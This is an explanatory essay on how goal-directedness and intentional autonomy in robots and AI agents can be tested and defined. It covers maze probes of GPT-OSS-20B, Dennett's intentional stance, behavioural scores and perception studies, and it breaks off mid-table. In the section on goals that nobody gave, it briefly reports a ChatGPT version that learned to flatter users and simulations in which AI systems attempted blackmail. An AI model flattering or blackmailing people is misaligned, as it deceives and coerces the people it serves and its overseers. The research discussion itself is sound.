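In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model's behaviour and also searched its network for a representation of the goal. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a small maze drawn in text, with symbols for the walls, open cells, agent and goal. The model could see the whole maze and chose one move at a time. The researchers compared its moves with the shortest route.

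The agent chose one of the best available moves 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without obstacles, but its accuracy fell to 66.6% on the most maze-like ones. Reflecting the grid, rotating it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. An agent that had only learned to go right, as the CoinRun agents may have, would have failed on a reflected grid.

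The researchers also blocked the route with a locked door, and the model collected the key in every run and reached the goal. They then removed the door, which made the key useless, much as illness made the rats' food worthless. The model now picked up the key in only 17% of runs, so it mostly stopped pursuing something that no longer helped. But 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

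In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. If it would have taken each route about half the time without the key, then the key modestly increased its preference for that route. The comparison would be stronger with figures for how often the model took each route when neither had a key.

### What the probes found

Arghal and colleagues looked for the goal inside the network by training probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity. For each cell in the grid, a probe predicted whether it contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The better type of probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. It often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal. When the researchers took only the cell it rated most likely to be the goal, that cell was on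 average less than two cells from the real goal, even on the largest grids. The model therefore seems to contain an approximate map of the maze.

Suppose the goal is to the agent's right and the agent moves up. This is a mistake on the real grid, but the move makes sense if the map that the probe reads from the model puts the goal above the agent. Averaged across grid sizes, 57.9% of the model's mistakes were good moves on its own map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in grids with few obstacles. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

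The model's behaviour and internal activity broadly agree. The model heads for the goal, its activity shows roughly where the goal is, and on average 82.5% of its moves are right on the map that the probe read from that activity. Slightly more, about 87%, are right on the real grid. Moves that are wrong on the probe's map are usually right on the real one, in 86.6% of cases on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest. The model must therefore be using information that the probe's map leaves out.

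Another probe was used to predict the model's coming moves. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the next five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing, but this fell after the reasoning. Information about the whole maze also became harder to read, with the map probe's accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. After the reasoning, the network's activity seems to contain less information about the layout and the longer route, and more about the next step.

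A probe can find information that the network never uses. To check whether it did use the information, Arghal and colleagues took the network's activity from a second run, in which the goal or the agent was in a different place, and copied it into the original run. Copying a single layer changed the chosen move in none of 456 attempts, while copying all layers at once always changed it. But when the same move was right in both runs, copying left it unchanged in all 144 attempts, so copying didn't just disrupt the network.

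Like other failed edits, the failed copies are only weak evidence against a stored goal. The successful copies show that the copied activity controls the move, but not which part of that activity, if any, represents the goal. Copying the activity in every layer for the part of the text that contains the maze is close to giving the model a different maze.

### Would a guarantee change what the agent does?

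Ward and colleagues turn this kind of experiment into a definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent as the one it chose. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were sure to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends them to grow.

In symbols, let *a* be what the agent does, *a*′ an alternative and *o* the outcome. *U* is the agent's expected utility, which scores how good the results are by its own standards. The agent intends *o* if, for some *a*′,

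*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a*′ with *o* guaranteed).

An agent can also act for several reasons at once, none of which would be enough alone. The definition therefore allows *o* to be a set of outcomes, but it must be the smallest set that is enough, so that outcomes that make no difference are left out.

Suppose the planner knocks over and breaks a vase on its way to the charger. Did it intend to break the vase? The planner gets 20 points for a full battery and loses 1 point for each minute of driving. Breaking the vase doesn't affect its score. The route past the vase takes 4 minutes, so driving to the charger scores 20 − 4 = 16. The alternative is to stay where it is.

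| Outcome guaranteed | Score for staying put | As good as driving (16)? | Did the planner intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | – |
| Vase broken | 0 | No | No |
| Battery full | 20 | Yes | Yes |

If the vase were certain to break anyway, the planner would still have to drive to the charger, so breaking the vase was a side effect. If its battery were certain to be full, the planner could stay where it was, and staying would be worth 20. Guaranteeing the broken vase as well would not change that value, so the smallest set of outcomes contains only the full battery.

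The answer depends partly on which alternatives we consider. Suppose there is also a 9-minute detour around the vase, which scores 20 − 9 = 11. Guaranteeing a full battery wouldn't raise that score, because the planner already gets a full battery by taking the detour. Guaranteeing that it would arrive in 4 minutes would raise the score to 16. So compared with the detour, the planner took the route past the vase to save time.

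Intended outcomes also include the means to an end, such as getting the beans in Ward and colleagues' example of a robot that fetches coffee. If the vase stands in a narrow doorway on the only route to the charger, the planner intends to clear the doorway, because it could leave the vase alone and still charge if the doorway were certain to be clear. It doesn't intend to break the vase, because a broken vase that stayed in the doorway wouldn't help.

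Ward and colleagues deliberately define direct intent, which covers only what the agent was trying to bring about. An owner might find this too lenient on a planner that knew the vase would break, and some legal uses of "intent" also include almost certain side effects. The narrower definition explains why the planner took its route, but doesn't settle whether anyone should have let it.

### Trying the guarantee on real systems

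To calculate with scores, an observer must know what the agent wants and believes. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which the observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice whatever outcome the observer fixes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

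To test the robot with the planner, an experimenter could break the vase in advance and see whether the robot still takes the same route. The experimenter could also charge its battery and see whether it stays put. The original planner stores only a destination, so the robot would drive to the charger even with a full battery. If it also stayed at the charger after someone carried it there, this would show that it intends to be at the charger, but not that it intends to charge.

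Ward and colleagues apply the test to the CoinRun agents by putting the coin directly in front of them, which almost guarantees that they can get it. The agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level still went to the end, so collecting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The agent trained with coins in many places no longer went to the end, which suggests that it had been going there for the coin.

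They also tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading language model. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it told him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help.

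Another result shows how the test can misidentify intent. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn to make the explosive, since it stopped helping once he said he already knew. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or that naming it may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm.

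An observer could make the same mistake about the planner. If someone breaks the vase in advance and leaves the pieces on the floor, the planner might change its route because the pieces are in its way. An observer who saw only the new route might conclude that breaking the vase had been the planner's goal. A fair test would remove the pieces or leave them out of the planner's way.

The behavioural version also attributes intentions to some very simple systems. A thermostat stops heating when another heater keeps the room warm, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their test covers a very broad range of systems but think it suits those that behave most like rational agents. Kim and colleagues require an internal representation, which this test can't detect because it measures only changes in behaviour.

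### What the tests cannot show

A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food has been devalued may still be pressing for the food. Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that some rats had to taste the food again after their illness before they pressed less. Until then, they had apparently not learned that the food was now unpleasant. Outcome devaluation can therefore fail to detect a goal when the animal's information about it is out of date. Even when the test detects a goal, it can't show how the animal represents that goal.

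Moving the coin rules it out as the agent's goal but doesn't show what other goal the agent has, if any. An agent that runs to the right-hand end might be aiming for the end of the level or for the wall there, or it might just tend to run right. Telling these apart would require levels with the wall in the middle or the end on the left, and such tests can only separate possibilities that someone has thought of.

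Success on the robot tests can also have more than one explanation. A model trained with a bowl in 50 places might aim for the bowl, or it might have learned 50 movements and a way to choose between them. Testing it with the bowl in places between those 50 would help distinguish the two, though a network could still succeed by blending two stored movements. A robot arm that fails every time may have a goal it can't reach or no goal at all, and the benchmark's success rate doesn't show which.

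Looking inside a network can help with such cases, but a probe can detect only what its designers trained it to find. Arghal and colleagues chose agents, goals and walls because those matter in a maze. A kitchen robot could have a goal that the probe has no label for. Ward and colleagues' test has a similar limitation, because the observer must divide the world into outcomes the same way the agent does. If the planner treats "vase out of the doorway" and "vase broken" as a single event, guaranteeing one without the other won't reveal what the planner intended.

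These tests can show that one description of a robot's goal predicts its behaviour better than another. But some philosophers argue that even perfect results would not establish an objective fact about the robot.

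## Whether a robot's goal is in the robot or in the observer's description

Kim and colleagues place the goal inside the robot. By their definition, the planner would have the goal of reaching its charger even if nobody were watching, because the location in its memory would still control where it drives. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives observers a larger role. He holds that a system has a goal if an observer can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as a rational agent with that goal, whether or not anyone can find the goal inside it.

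### The intentional stance

Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he called stances. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of each. Chemists take the physical stance when they use the laws of physics to predict how molecules will behave. A driver takes the design stance when she expects the brake pedal to slow the car because its makers designed it to. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

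Suppose someone piles boxes in the corridor between the planner and its charger. An engineer could work out from the robot's code what it will do next. A cleaner who has never seen the code can reason that the robot wants to charge and can see the boxes, so it will take the other corridor. She would probably be right, and the same reasoning would work for a planner with completely different software.

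On Dennett's view, whether a robot has a goal isn't simply up to the observer. If the cleaner assumes that the wanderer wants to charge, her predictions will be no better than guesses, however firmly she believes in them.

Dennett's view also fits how people treat one another. People were confident about each other's goals long before anyone knew what a brain does. If a surgeon looked inside a woman's head and found nothing resembling a stored goal, we wouldn't conclude that she had never meant to catch the noon train. A defender of Dennett can therefore ask why a robot should need a stored goal when nobody holds people to that standard.

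*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weaker version of the view, that we are justified in attributing a goal when doing so helps us predict behaviour. Someone could accept this and still think that an internal state makes the attribution true, just as a fever can justify diagnosing an infection without being the infection. Kim and colleagues' definition conflicts only with the stronger claim that successful prediction is all there is to having a goal.

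### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues developed a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea. They start with a utility function, which scores each outcome by how much an agent with a particular goal would want it. They then measure how much better they can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. A mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at finding it, so they use a family of predictions in which the probability of each option *d* is proportional to exp(β × *U*(*d*)). *U*(*d*) is the option's expected utility, and β describes how reliably the mouse picks the better option. When β is 0, the mouse picks either side with equal probability, and when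 β is large, it almost always goes to the cheese. They use the value of β that best fits the mouse's behaviour. For any given level of success, this formula requires the fewest further assumptions about behaviour, so they call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction gives the cheese a probability of 80%, so the average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A prediction that gives each option a probability of 50% averages ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

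The same calculation works for the charger robots. Imagine a room on either side of the robot's starting point. Before each run, someone tosses a coin to decide which room gets the charger, hangs the lamp above it and gives the planner its location. If reaching the charger is the goal, the scores are as follows:

| Robot | How often it picks the charger's room | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 100% | 0.69 |
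| Light-follower | 100% | 0.69 |
| Light-follower with a dirty sensor | 80% | 0.19 |
| Wanderer | 50% | 0 |
| Light-follower with swapped wires | 0% | 0.69 |

The robot with swapped wires scores as high as the planner because always avoiding the charger is as unlikely to be a coincidence as always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits with measuring how likely a performance is to be an accident, but say one could give such systems a negative score instead.

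If a second coin toss decides where to hang the lamp, the light-follower's score for the charger falls to zero, and its score for the lamp is 0.69. The planner still scores 0.69 for the charger, but so would the robot whose fixed wiring follows a beacon in the charger. On Dennett's view, there is no reason to score the planner and the beacon-follower differently, although by Kim and colleagues' standard only the planner knows its goal.

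### What the observer has to choose

A system's score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If those outcomes are the system's own movements, any system with fully predictable movements can get the top score, because some utility function ranks exactly those movements highest. A toy that drives in a circle would then count as perfectly directed at driving in a circle. MacDermott and colleagues can avoid this result by scoring a system on outcomes other than its own actions, but someone still has to choose those outcomes.

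In their experiments, the way an observer described the goal also affected the agent's score. A simulated agent had to cross a grid to reach a corner while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the agent's score for that goal fell, even though it behaved optimally every time. A larger goal is easier to reach by chance, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. They also had an algorithm search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The score for that function stayed higher, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and the algorithm could treat those squares alone as the goal.

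MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness. A low score may mean only that the observer left out the variable that the system's goal is about.

### The argument that nobody can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behavioural measures nor internal probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

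1. A behavioural measure compares what a system does with what would be best for a goal, so it needs a model of the system, its options and the goal.
2. For some goals, random behaviour is as good as any other, so the comparison can't distinguish a system that pursues the goal from one that doesn't.
3. Every goal has more and less specific versions, and there is no general way to tell which version a system has.
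4. The usual models assume a single agent, and models of several agents that respond to each other quickly become too large to compute.
5. A behavioural score therefore shows how well a model fits a system, and not an objective property of the system.
6. Very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so a probe has no common internal sign to look for.
7. Part of what makes something an agent's goal may lie outside the agent.
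8. Internal probes therefore can't reveal an objective property either.

Their examples of cases where random behaviour does as well as any other include a grid with no cheese, a stone that can't move, and a black hole that the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero when a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally directed at the cheese. But if every possible behaviour scores zero, the test provides no evidence either way. To find out whether a mouse is after cheese, an observer needs a grid where the mouse's moves affect whether it reaches any.

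The problem of more and less specific goals is harder to solve, and resembles Okasha's point that behaviour underdetermines the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask, for example, whether the mouse would accept a replacement piece of cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. No set of tests can narrow the descriptions to one, but tests can rule some out whatever the observer thinks, as moving the lamp ruled some out for the light-follower.

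Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate the problem of several agents with two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Two planners sharing a charger would raise the same difficulty. But a goal can be too hard to measure and still be a fact about the robot. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something isn't evidence of its absence.

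They use an experiment to argue against probes. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode their goals directly. This is weak evidence about robots, because a network that sorts data points into two classes doesn't steer towards anything, so its task may not be a goal. The program also read only weights, which are fixed settings, whereas the probes that located the goal in a maze-solving language model read the network's activity while it was working.

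There can be a fact about what each robot stores even if different robots store it in different forms. One planner might store its charger's coordinates and another a photograph of the charger. A probe trained to find coordinates would miss the photograph, but editing either one would send its robot somewhere else.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about the outside world affects the definition of intentional autonomy. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, the planner's memory contains "cell 7", and only the layout of the building makes cell 7 the charger's location. If someone copied that memory into a robot in another building, cell 7 might be a broom cupboard. Kim and colleagues would therefore have to accept that the state that steers the robot is inside it, but that what the state stands for depends partly on the building.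 What it stands for does not depend on how an observer describes the robot.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection is strongest against people who rely on Dennett but claim to have measured a hidden property. On Dennett's account, several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, so a score describes the relation between a system and a model. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

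### What an internal representation adds

Someone who thinks that representations determine whether a goal is in the robot can point out that the planner and the beacon-follower both score 0.69 for the charger, but only the planner passes the editing test. This difference doesn't depend on who makes the edit or what they believe about robots.

Knowing about the representation also improves prediction, which is what matters on Dennett's view. If the beacon failed, someone who had looked inside the two robots would expect the planner to reach the charger and the other robot to get lost, while someone who had only watched them would have no reason to expect a difference. MacDermott and colleagues concede that a utility function may predict behaviour well in familiar conditions and fail in new ones. They suggest that reverse-engineering a network might reveal goals more robustly, but chose a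 behavioural measure because they thought it more practical for now.

A follower of Dennett could reply that failed beacons and edited memories are just more situations in which to predict behaviour. On this view, the planner has a goal because treating it as having one still predicts what it does in these situations. The two sides would then agree about which robots have goals in most cases. They would still disagree about whether the planner's goal consists in the stored destination, or whether the stored destination only explains why the predictions succeed.

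Research on animals raises a problem for the view that having a goal requires representing it. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain activity in mice that tracked their progress through a task, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer from this that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. An engineer might build a robot that stores "halfway through the trip" but no destination. Changing this to "nearly finished" might make the robot try to dock too early, which would show that the stored state guides its behavior, but not that the state represents being at the charger. On Kim and colleagues' definition, it is unclear whether this robot would know its goal.

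### What people attribute to robots

Kim and colleagues cite *Robots As Intentional Agents* by Wiese, Metta and Wykowska (2017) for richer notions of intention than their own. But that review is mainly about how to design robots that people *perceive* as intentional, so that people accept the robots as social companions. Wiese and her co-authors write that "mind is in the eye of the beholder", because whether people attribute a mind to something depends partly on the people themselves. For example, people who need social connection are more likely to see human characteristics in things that aren't human. Wiese's team thinks a robot's behaviour probably matters more than its appearance, but says researchers still need to test this.

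People may also respond differently to the same robot depending on what someone has told them about it. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* (2016) describes experiments on how another face's gaze directs people's attention. The effect was larger for pictures of human faces than of robot faces. But the robot's gaze had as large an effect as a human's when participants believed that a human controlled it. The effect of the human face fell to the robot's level when they believed that the face was a mannequin's. The robot's gaze therefore had more influence when people thought the robot had an operator, in which case it would have less operational autonomy and the intention would be the operator's.

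Marchesi and colleagues asked 106 people to explain the behaviour of the humanoid robot iCub. Each of 34 scenarios showed the robot in three photographs, with a mechanical explanation, such as calibration, and a mental one, such as curiosity. Participants placed a slider between 0 (completely mechanical) and 100 (completely mental). The overall average was 40.7, but scenario averages ranged from 10.1 to 78.2. Among the 89 participants unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations on average and 27 towards mental ones.

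Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance towards a robot, and their results support this modest claim. Their main statistical test compared the average score with zero, but the average would be zero only if everyone chose the most mechanical answer every time. They had no satisfactory comparison with a human, because explanations such as motor calibration sound strange when applied to a person. Ten scenarios also included digitally edited photographs, so participants may have been explaining events that never happened. Marchesi and colleagues also say that people can adopt the intentional stance towards a robot that has no true intentionality.

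In other surveys, people rated a robot's behaviour about as intentional as the same behaviour by a human. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (2019) cautions that these surveys used written scenarios or pictures, so they show what people think about a behaviour in the abstract, not how they react to it directly. People also differ in how readily they attribute mental states to robots, and *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) introduces a task to measure these differences.

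### Ratings of goals on the perception scale

Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Toward RAPS*, developed the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale to measure how autonomous people think a robot is. The scale has three items for each of the five components in Beer and colleagues' definition of autonomy: sensing, planning, acting, goals and freedom from external control. People rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 7. The goal items state that the robot intends to achieve goals, can set goals for itself, and would change its behaviour if its goals required it.

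In their experiment, 76 people each played three games in which they spent resources that a distant robot collected. The robot regularly assessed which resource the player needed most. In one game it asked the player to choose what to collect next, in another it proposed a resource and asked for confirmation, and in the third it announced its choice. The average rating across all 15 items was 4.1 when the robot asked the player to choose, 4.4 when it asked for confirmation and 4.9 when it announced its choice. Ratings for planning, acting and freedom from control differed between the games, but the researchers found no effect on ratings for sensing or goals.

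Sousa Silva and colleagues had expected the goal ratings to change, because a robot that asks for instructions might seem less able to set its own goals. They suspect that their goal items weren't sensitive enough. But the ratings may have been accurate, because the robot was trying to collect the most useful resource in all three games and only the amount of human involvement changed. In Kim and colleagues' terms, human involvement affects operational autonomy but need not affect intentional autonomy. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because it didn't compare a robot that had a goal with one that didn't. Researchers could make that comparison by having people rate the wanderer and the planner.

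Studies like these can show which cues make people see a goal in a robot and how much observers disagree, but not that the robot meets Kim and colleagues' conditions. A person watching the light-follower and the planner from a doorway would have no reason to rate them differently, and someone who didn't know a robot had an operator might well attribute the operator's goals to the robot.

High ratings wouldn't establish that a robot has a goal on Dennett's view either, because his standard is whether attributing the goal helps predict the robot's behaviour. Participants in these studies judged explanations and rated statements, but didn't have to predict what the robot would do next. A better test of Dennett's idea would have people watch a robot and then predict where it will go after its charger is moved. If those who attributed a goal to the robot made better predictions than those who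 didn't, the attribution would be justified by his standard. But they could predict the planner and the beacon-follower equally well, so their success wouldn't show whether the robot had stored a destination.

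## Goals given by people, goals of the robot's own, and degrees of autonomy

The destination in the planner's memory may be a fact about the planner, but a person may have typed it in. People also built the robot and wrote the program that finds its routes. One could object that its goal is really a human goal stored in a machine, and that no robot has intentional autonomy.

Kim and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with the example of a child whose parents have grounded her. She has lost some independence, but she can still think and set goals, so she keeps some autonomy. They argue that a robot can likewise behave purposefully even if it never escapes human influence.

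This is a good answer to anyone who thinks outside influence removes all autonomy. They mention Nietzsche's standard, which requires an autonomous person to be the cause of herself. Arguably nobody meets this standard, because every event has earlier causes.

### What the grounded child already had

Comparing the planner to a grounded child doesn't show that a goal people install can belong to the robot. The child already wanted to go to the cinema when her parents grounded her, and grounding took away her means of getting there. The planner had no goal until someone wrote "cell 7" in its destination entry. The comparison would fit a planner that was already on its way to the charger when someone shut it in a room.

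A closer comparison is a child whose parents raised her to want to be a violinist. Most people would say that playing the violin is her own goal at thirty, even though her parents gave it to her. But she can weigh it against her other wishes and give it up, which the planner can't do. Her parents also started with a child who already sought food and comfort. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes a similar point about dogs, which have dispositions before people train them, whereas a machine's behaviour comes directly from human engineering.

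In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Mäkelä and Hakli (2016) argue that even a robot with all the capacities that moral agency usually requires would lack autonomy and responsibility because it was engineered. They draw on Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it came to be the way it is.

If an exact copy of the planner came together by accident in a scrapyard, then on a history-based view the copy might be autonomous when the original was not, even though the two would behave identically from then on. That may be acceptable in a theory of blame, where people do ask how someone came to be the way they are, but it fits badly with a definition of what a robot does at runtime.

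Kim and colleagues say in their taxonomy that intentional autonomy concerns the robot's "internal, rather than externally imposed, goals". This wording is somewhat unclear, because the planner's goal is both internal (it is stored in the robot) and externally imposed (a person chose it). But they give a high rating to the robot whose makers specified its behaviour in advance, so they must care mainly about where the goal is at runtime, not who put it there.

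### Executing, choosing and generating goals

"Having its own goals" can mean several things that a robot might do:

| What the robot does | Example | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Executes a goal | Follows a stored route to cell 7 | The destination and the route |
| Chooses subgoals | Decides to go through the side door to reach cell 7 | The destination |
| Chooses among goals | Picks the charger over a waiting parcel | The options and a way to compare them |
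| Generates goals | Decides to look behind a door that nobody mentioned | A rule that favours unexplored places |

All four robots could meet the definition of intentional autonomy if the one with the stored route also uses its destination to correct its course. Kim and colleagues count the ability to set goals as cognitive autonomy, so a robot that generates its own goals doesn't necessarily have more intentional autonomy than one that carries out goals it is given.

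Even a robot that generates its own goals depends on something people gave it. Suppose it scores each doorway by how badly its map has predicted what lies behind similar ones, and makes the doorway with the worst score its next destination. Somebody decided that the robot should seek surprises, even though nobody told it to visit that particular room. That decision isn't enough to make the visit a subgoal of exploring, as an objector could claim. Evolution may explain why a woman is curious, but that doesn't make learning chess a subgoal of reproduction.

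Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, takes the objector's side. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An artificial system can be autonomous in the sense of pursuing goals, and even of setting some.
2. The goals it sets help it to achieve higher-level goals.
3. People set those higher-level goals through research and design.
4. The system's goals therefore belong to people, and the system depends on them for its agency.

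Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It might learn for itself which messages are warning signs and decide to suggest a helpline, but it does so to serve the designers' goal of improving the user's well-being. Animals are different, in her view, because survival and reproduction can count as an animal's goals even if the animal can't represent them. If scientists made artificial organisms that reproduced, she would explain even the offspring by the research project's aims, such as saving the cost of building each generation from scratch.

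Popa still allows such systems a minimal kind of agency, which requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings and do something by itself according to a goal or norm. The goal can belong to someone else.

Her view and the taxonomy are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. She explains why the robot has its goal, and Kim and colleagues describe what the goal does inside the robot. But if a company goes bankrupt and forgets a delivery robot, the stored goal still guides the robot to its destination after everyone has stopped wanting the deliveries. It is odd to say that such a goal belongs only to people. Popa could reply that the designers' goal still explains the robot's behaviour, just as an architect's intentions explain a staircase after the architect has died.

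### Goals that nobody gave

Some goals don't come directly from people. If the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had a goal, it was one their trainers had not intended. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, concludes from cases like this that AI agents already promote goals of their own. It cites a version of ChatGPT that learned to flatter users and simulations in which AI systems sometimes attempted blackmail when their goals conflicted.

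*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) accepts that complex machines do things their makers never intended, but denies that this makes a machine's ends its own. On this view, people impose an artefact's ends from outside. Its unplanned behaviour arises because its many parts have causal powers of their own and interact with the environment in ways no designer fully anticipates.

A goal doesn't seem to become the robot's own just because nobody intended it. If a typing error sends the planner to cell 17 instead of cell 7, nobody intended that destination, but it is no more the robot's own goal than cell 7 would have been. The CoinRun case is stronger because the agent's learning produced the goal it pursued, though this shows only where the goal came from.

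*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) disregards where an agent's goals came from. It counts the agent as autonomous if nobody retains authority over its pursuit of those goals, even if people wrote them. If an owner can revoke or override the goals, the agent is merely delegated. By this test, the planner would become autonomous if its owner permanently gave up the right to change its destination, even though its memory and route would stay the same. The test usefully measures the owner's authority, but not how the robot's goal works.

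### Goals that matter to the robot

Pim Haselager (2005) looked for a middle way between roboticists, who associate autonomy with working unaided, and philosophers, who associate it with choosing one's goals. The blog post *Autonomy* (2007) summarises his proposal as saying that a system can have goals of its own without being free to choose them, if they matter to its success or failure. On this view, a robot owns a goal when the goal arises from its body and control system continually trying to keep its internal conditions stable (homeostasis). A robot that regulates its energy level is therefore pursuing a goal of its own, even though it can't decide to ignore it.

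Owning a goal is different from knowing it. In the late 1940s, W. Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, called tortoises, that could recharge themselves. As a tortoise's batteries ran down, its amplifier weakened, which made it less likely to turn away from bright light, including the light that marked its charging hutch. Haselager could say that the tortoise owned the goal of charging because it regulated its own energy, but it had no stored goal and so didn't know it in the sense that Kim and colleagues require. A delivery robot with a stored address knows its goal in that sense but doesn't own it in Haselager's, because delivering the parcel makes no difference to the robot's own condition.

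It is less clear that a low battery matters to the planner. A cat that runs out of food dies, but a planner with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and work as before once someone charges it. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks what could make a robot's engagement with the world meaningful for the robot, and looks for the answer in the continuity between life and mind. Some researchers have tried to give robots more at stake. *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy* studies a simulated robot whose behaviour depends on an artificial metabolism. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suspect that robots built to protect themselves would discover basic goals instead of getting them from designers. People would still contribute to those goals indirectly, by designing the robots to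 protect themselves.

Other accounts require a system to maintain much more than its battery. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) distinguish behavioural autonomy, which concerns how a system acts in its environment, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how it produces and maintains itself. Intentional autonomy is behavioural. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, think that goal-directedness also requires constitutive autonomy. An organism continually rebuilds the parts that keep it alive, so some courses of events preserve it and others destroy it. They take being goal-directed to mean favouring the courses that preserve it. They list "external goal assignment" among the ways a system can fail to qualify, which excludes both the thermostat and the planner.

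They also propose ways to measure the relevant kind of self-maintenance. One is the Semantic Closure Index, which concerns a system's "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into useful effects. An example might be the circuit that sends a robot to its charger when the voltage reading is low. Each interpreter is weighted by its importance to the system's survival. The index is the share of the total weight held by interpreters that work and that the system itself produces or maintains.

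Suppose the planner has a voltage circuit with a weight of 3 and a location reader with a weight of 2. Technicians build and repair both, so the index is 0 ÷ 5 = 0. If the robot could make and install its own voltage circuits, the index would be 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Letting the robot choose its own destinations would not change the index. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their measures preliminary and say that none is sufficient alone. They also accept that a non-living system could be an agent if it maintained itself in the right way.

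These accounts explain why food matters to a cat in a way that charging may not matter to a robot. They explain goals that work against survival less well. A homing torpedo destroys itself when it succeeds, but supporters of these accounts can accept this because they deny that the torpedo has a goal of its own. A woman on hunger strike, however, surely has a goal of her own, although pursuing it may kill her. One could reply that she has such goals only because she is a living thing that maintains itself in other ways. On that view, a robot that rebuilt its own circuits could also have delivering parcels as a goal of its own, even if the deliveries didn't benefit it.

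### How a yes-or-no condition can have degrees

The definition makes intentional autonomy a matter of degree, but a robot seems either to meet its two conditions or not. One solution is to treat the conditions as a minimum requirement. The wandering robot doesn't meet it and scores zero, while robots that do can have different degrees of intentional autonomy. This solution doesn't specify what to measure. Kim and colleagues say it is unclear what "full" autonomy would mean for any form except operational autonomy.

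A robot's autonomy could be measured on at least four scales: how well it resists disturbances, how long it pursues a goal, how many means it can use, and the level at which it sets goals. Suppose a pipe inspector spends three days crawling towards a location that an engineer gave it. It gets back on course after 19 out of 20 disturbances, but it can only crawl forwards or backwards. A tidying robot decides for itself which object to put away next, and can carry the object, push it, or clear a path first. It recovers from only 12 out of 20 disturbances and drops each goal after four minutes. The table gives each robot an invented score out of 10 on each scale.

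| Scale | Pipe inspector | Tidying robot |
|---|---|---|
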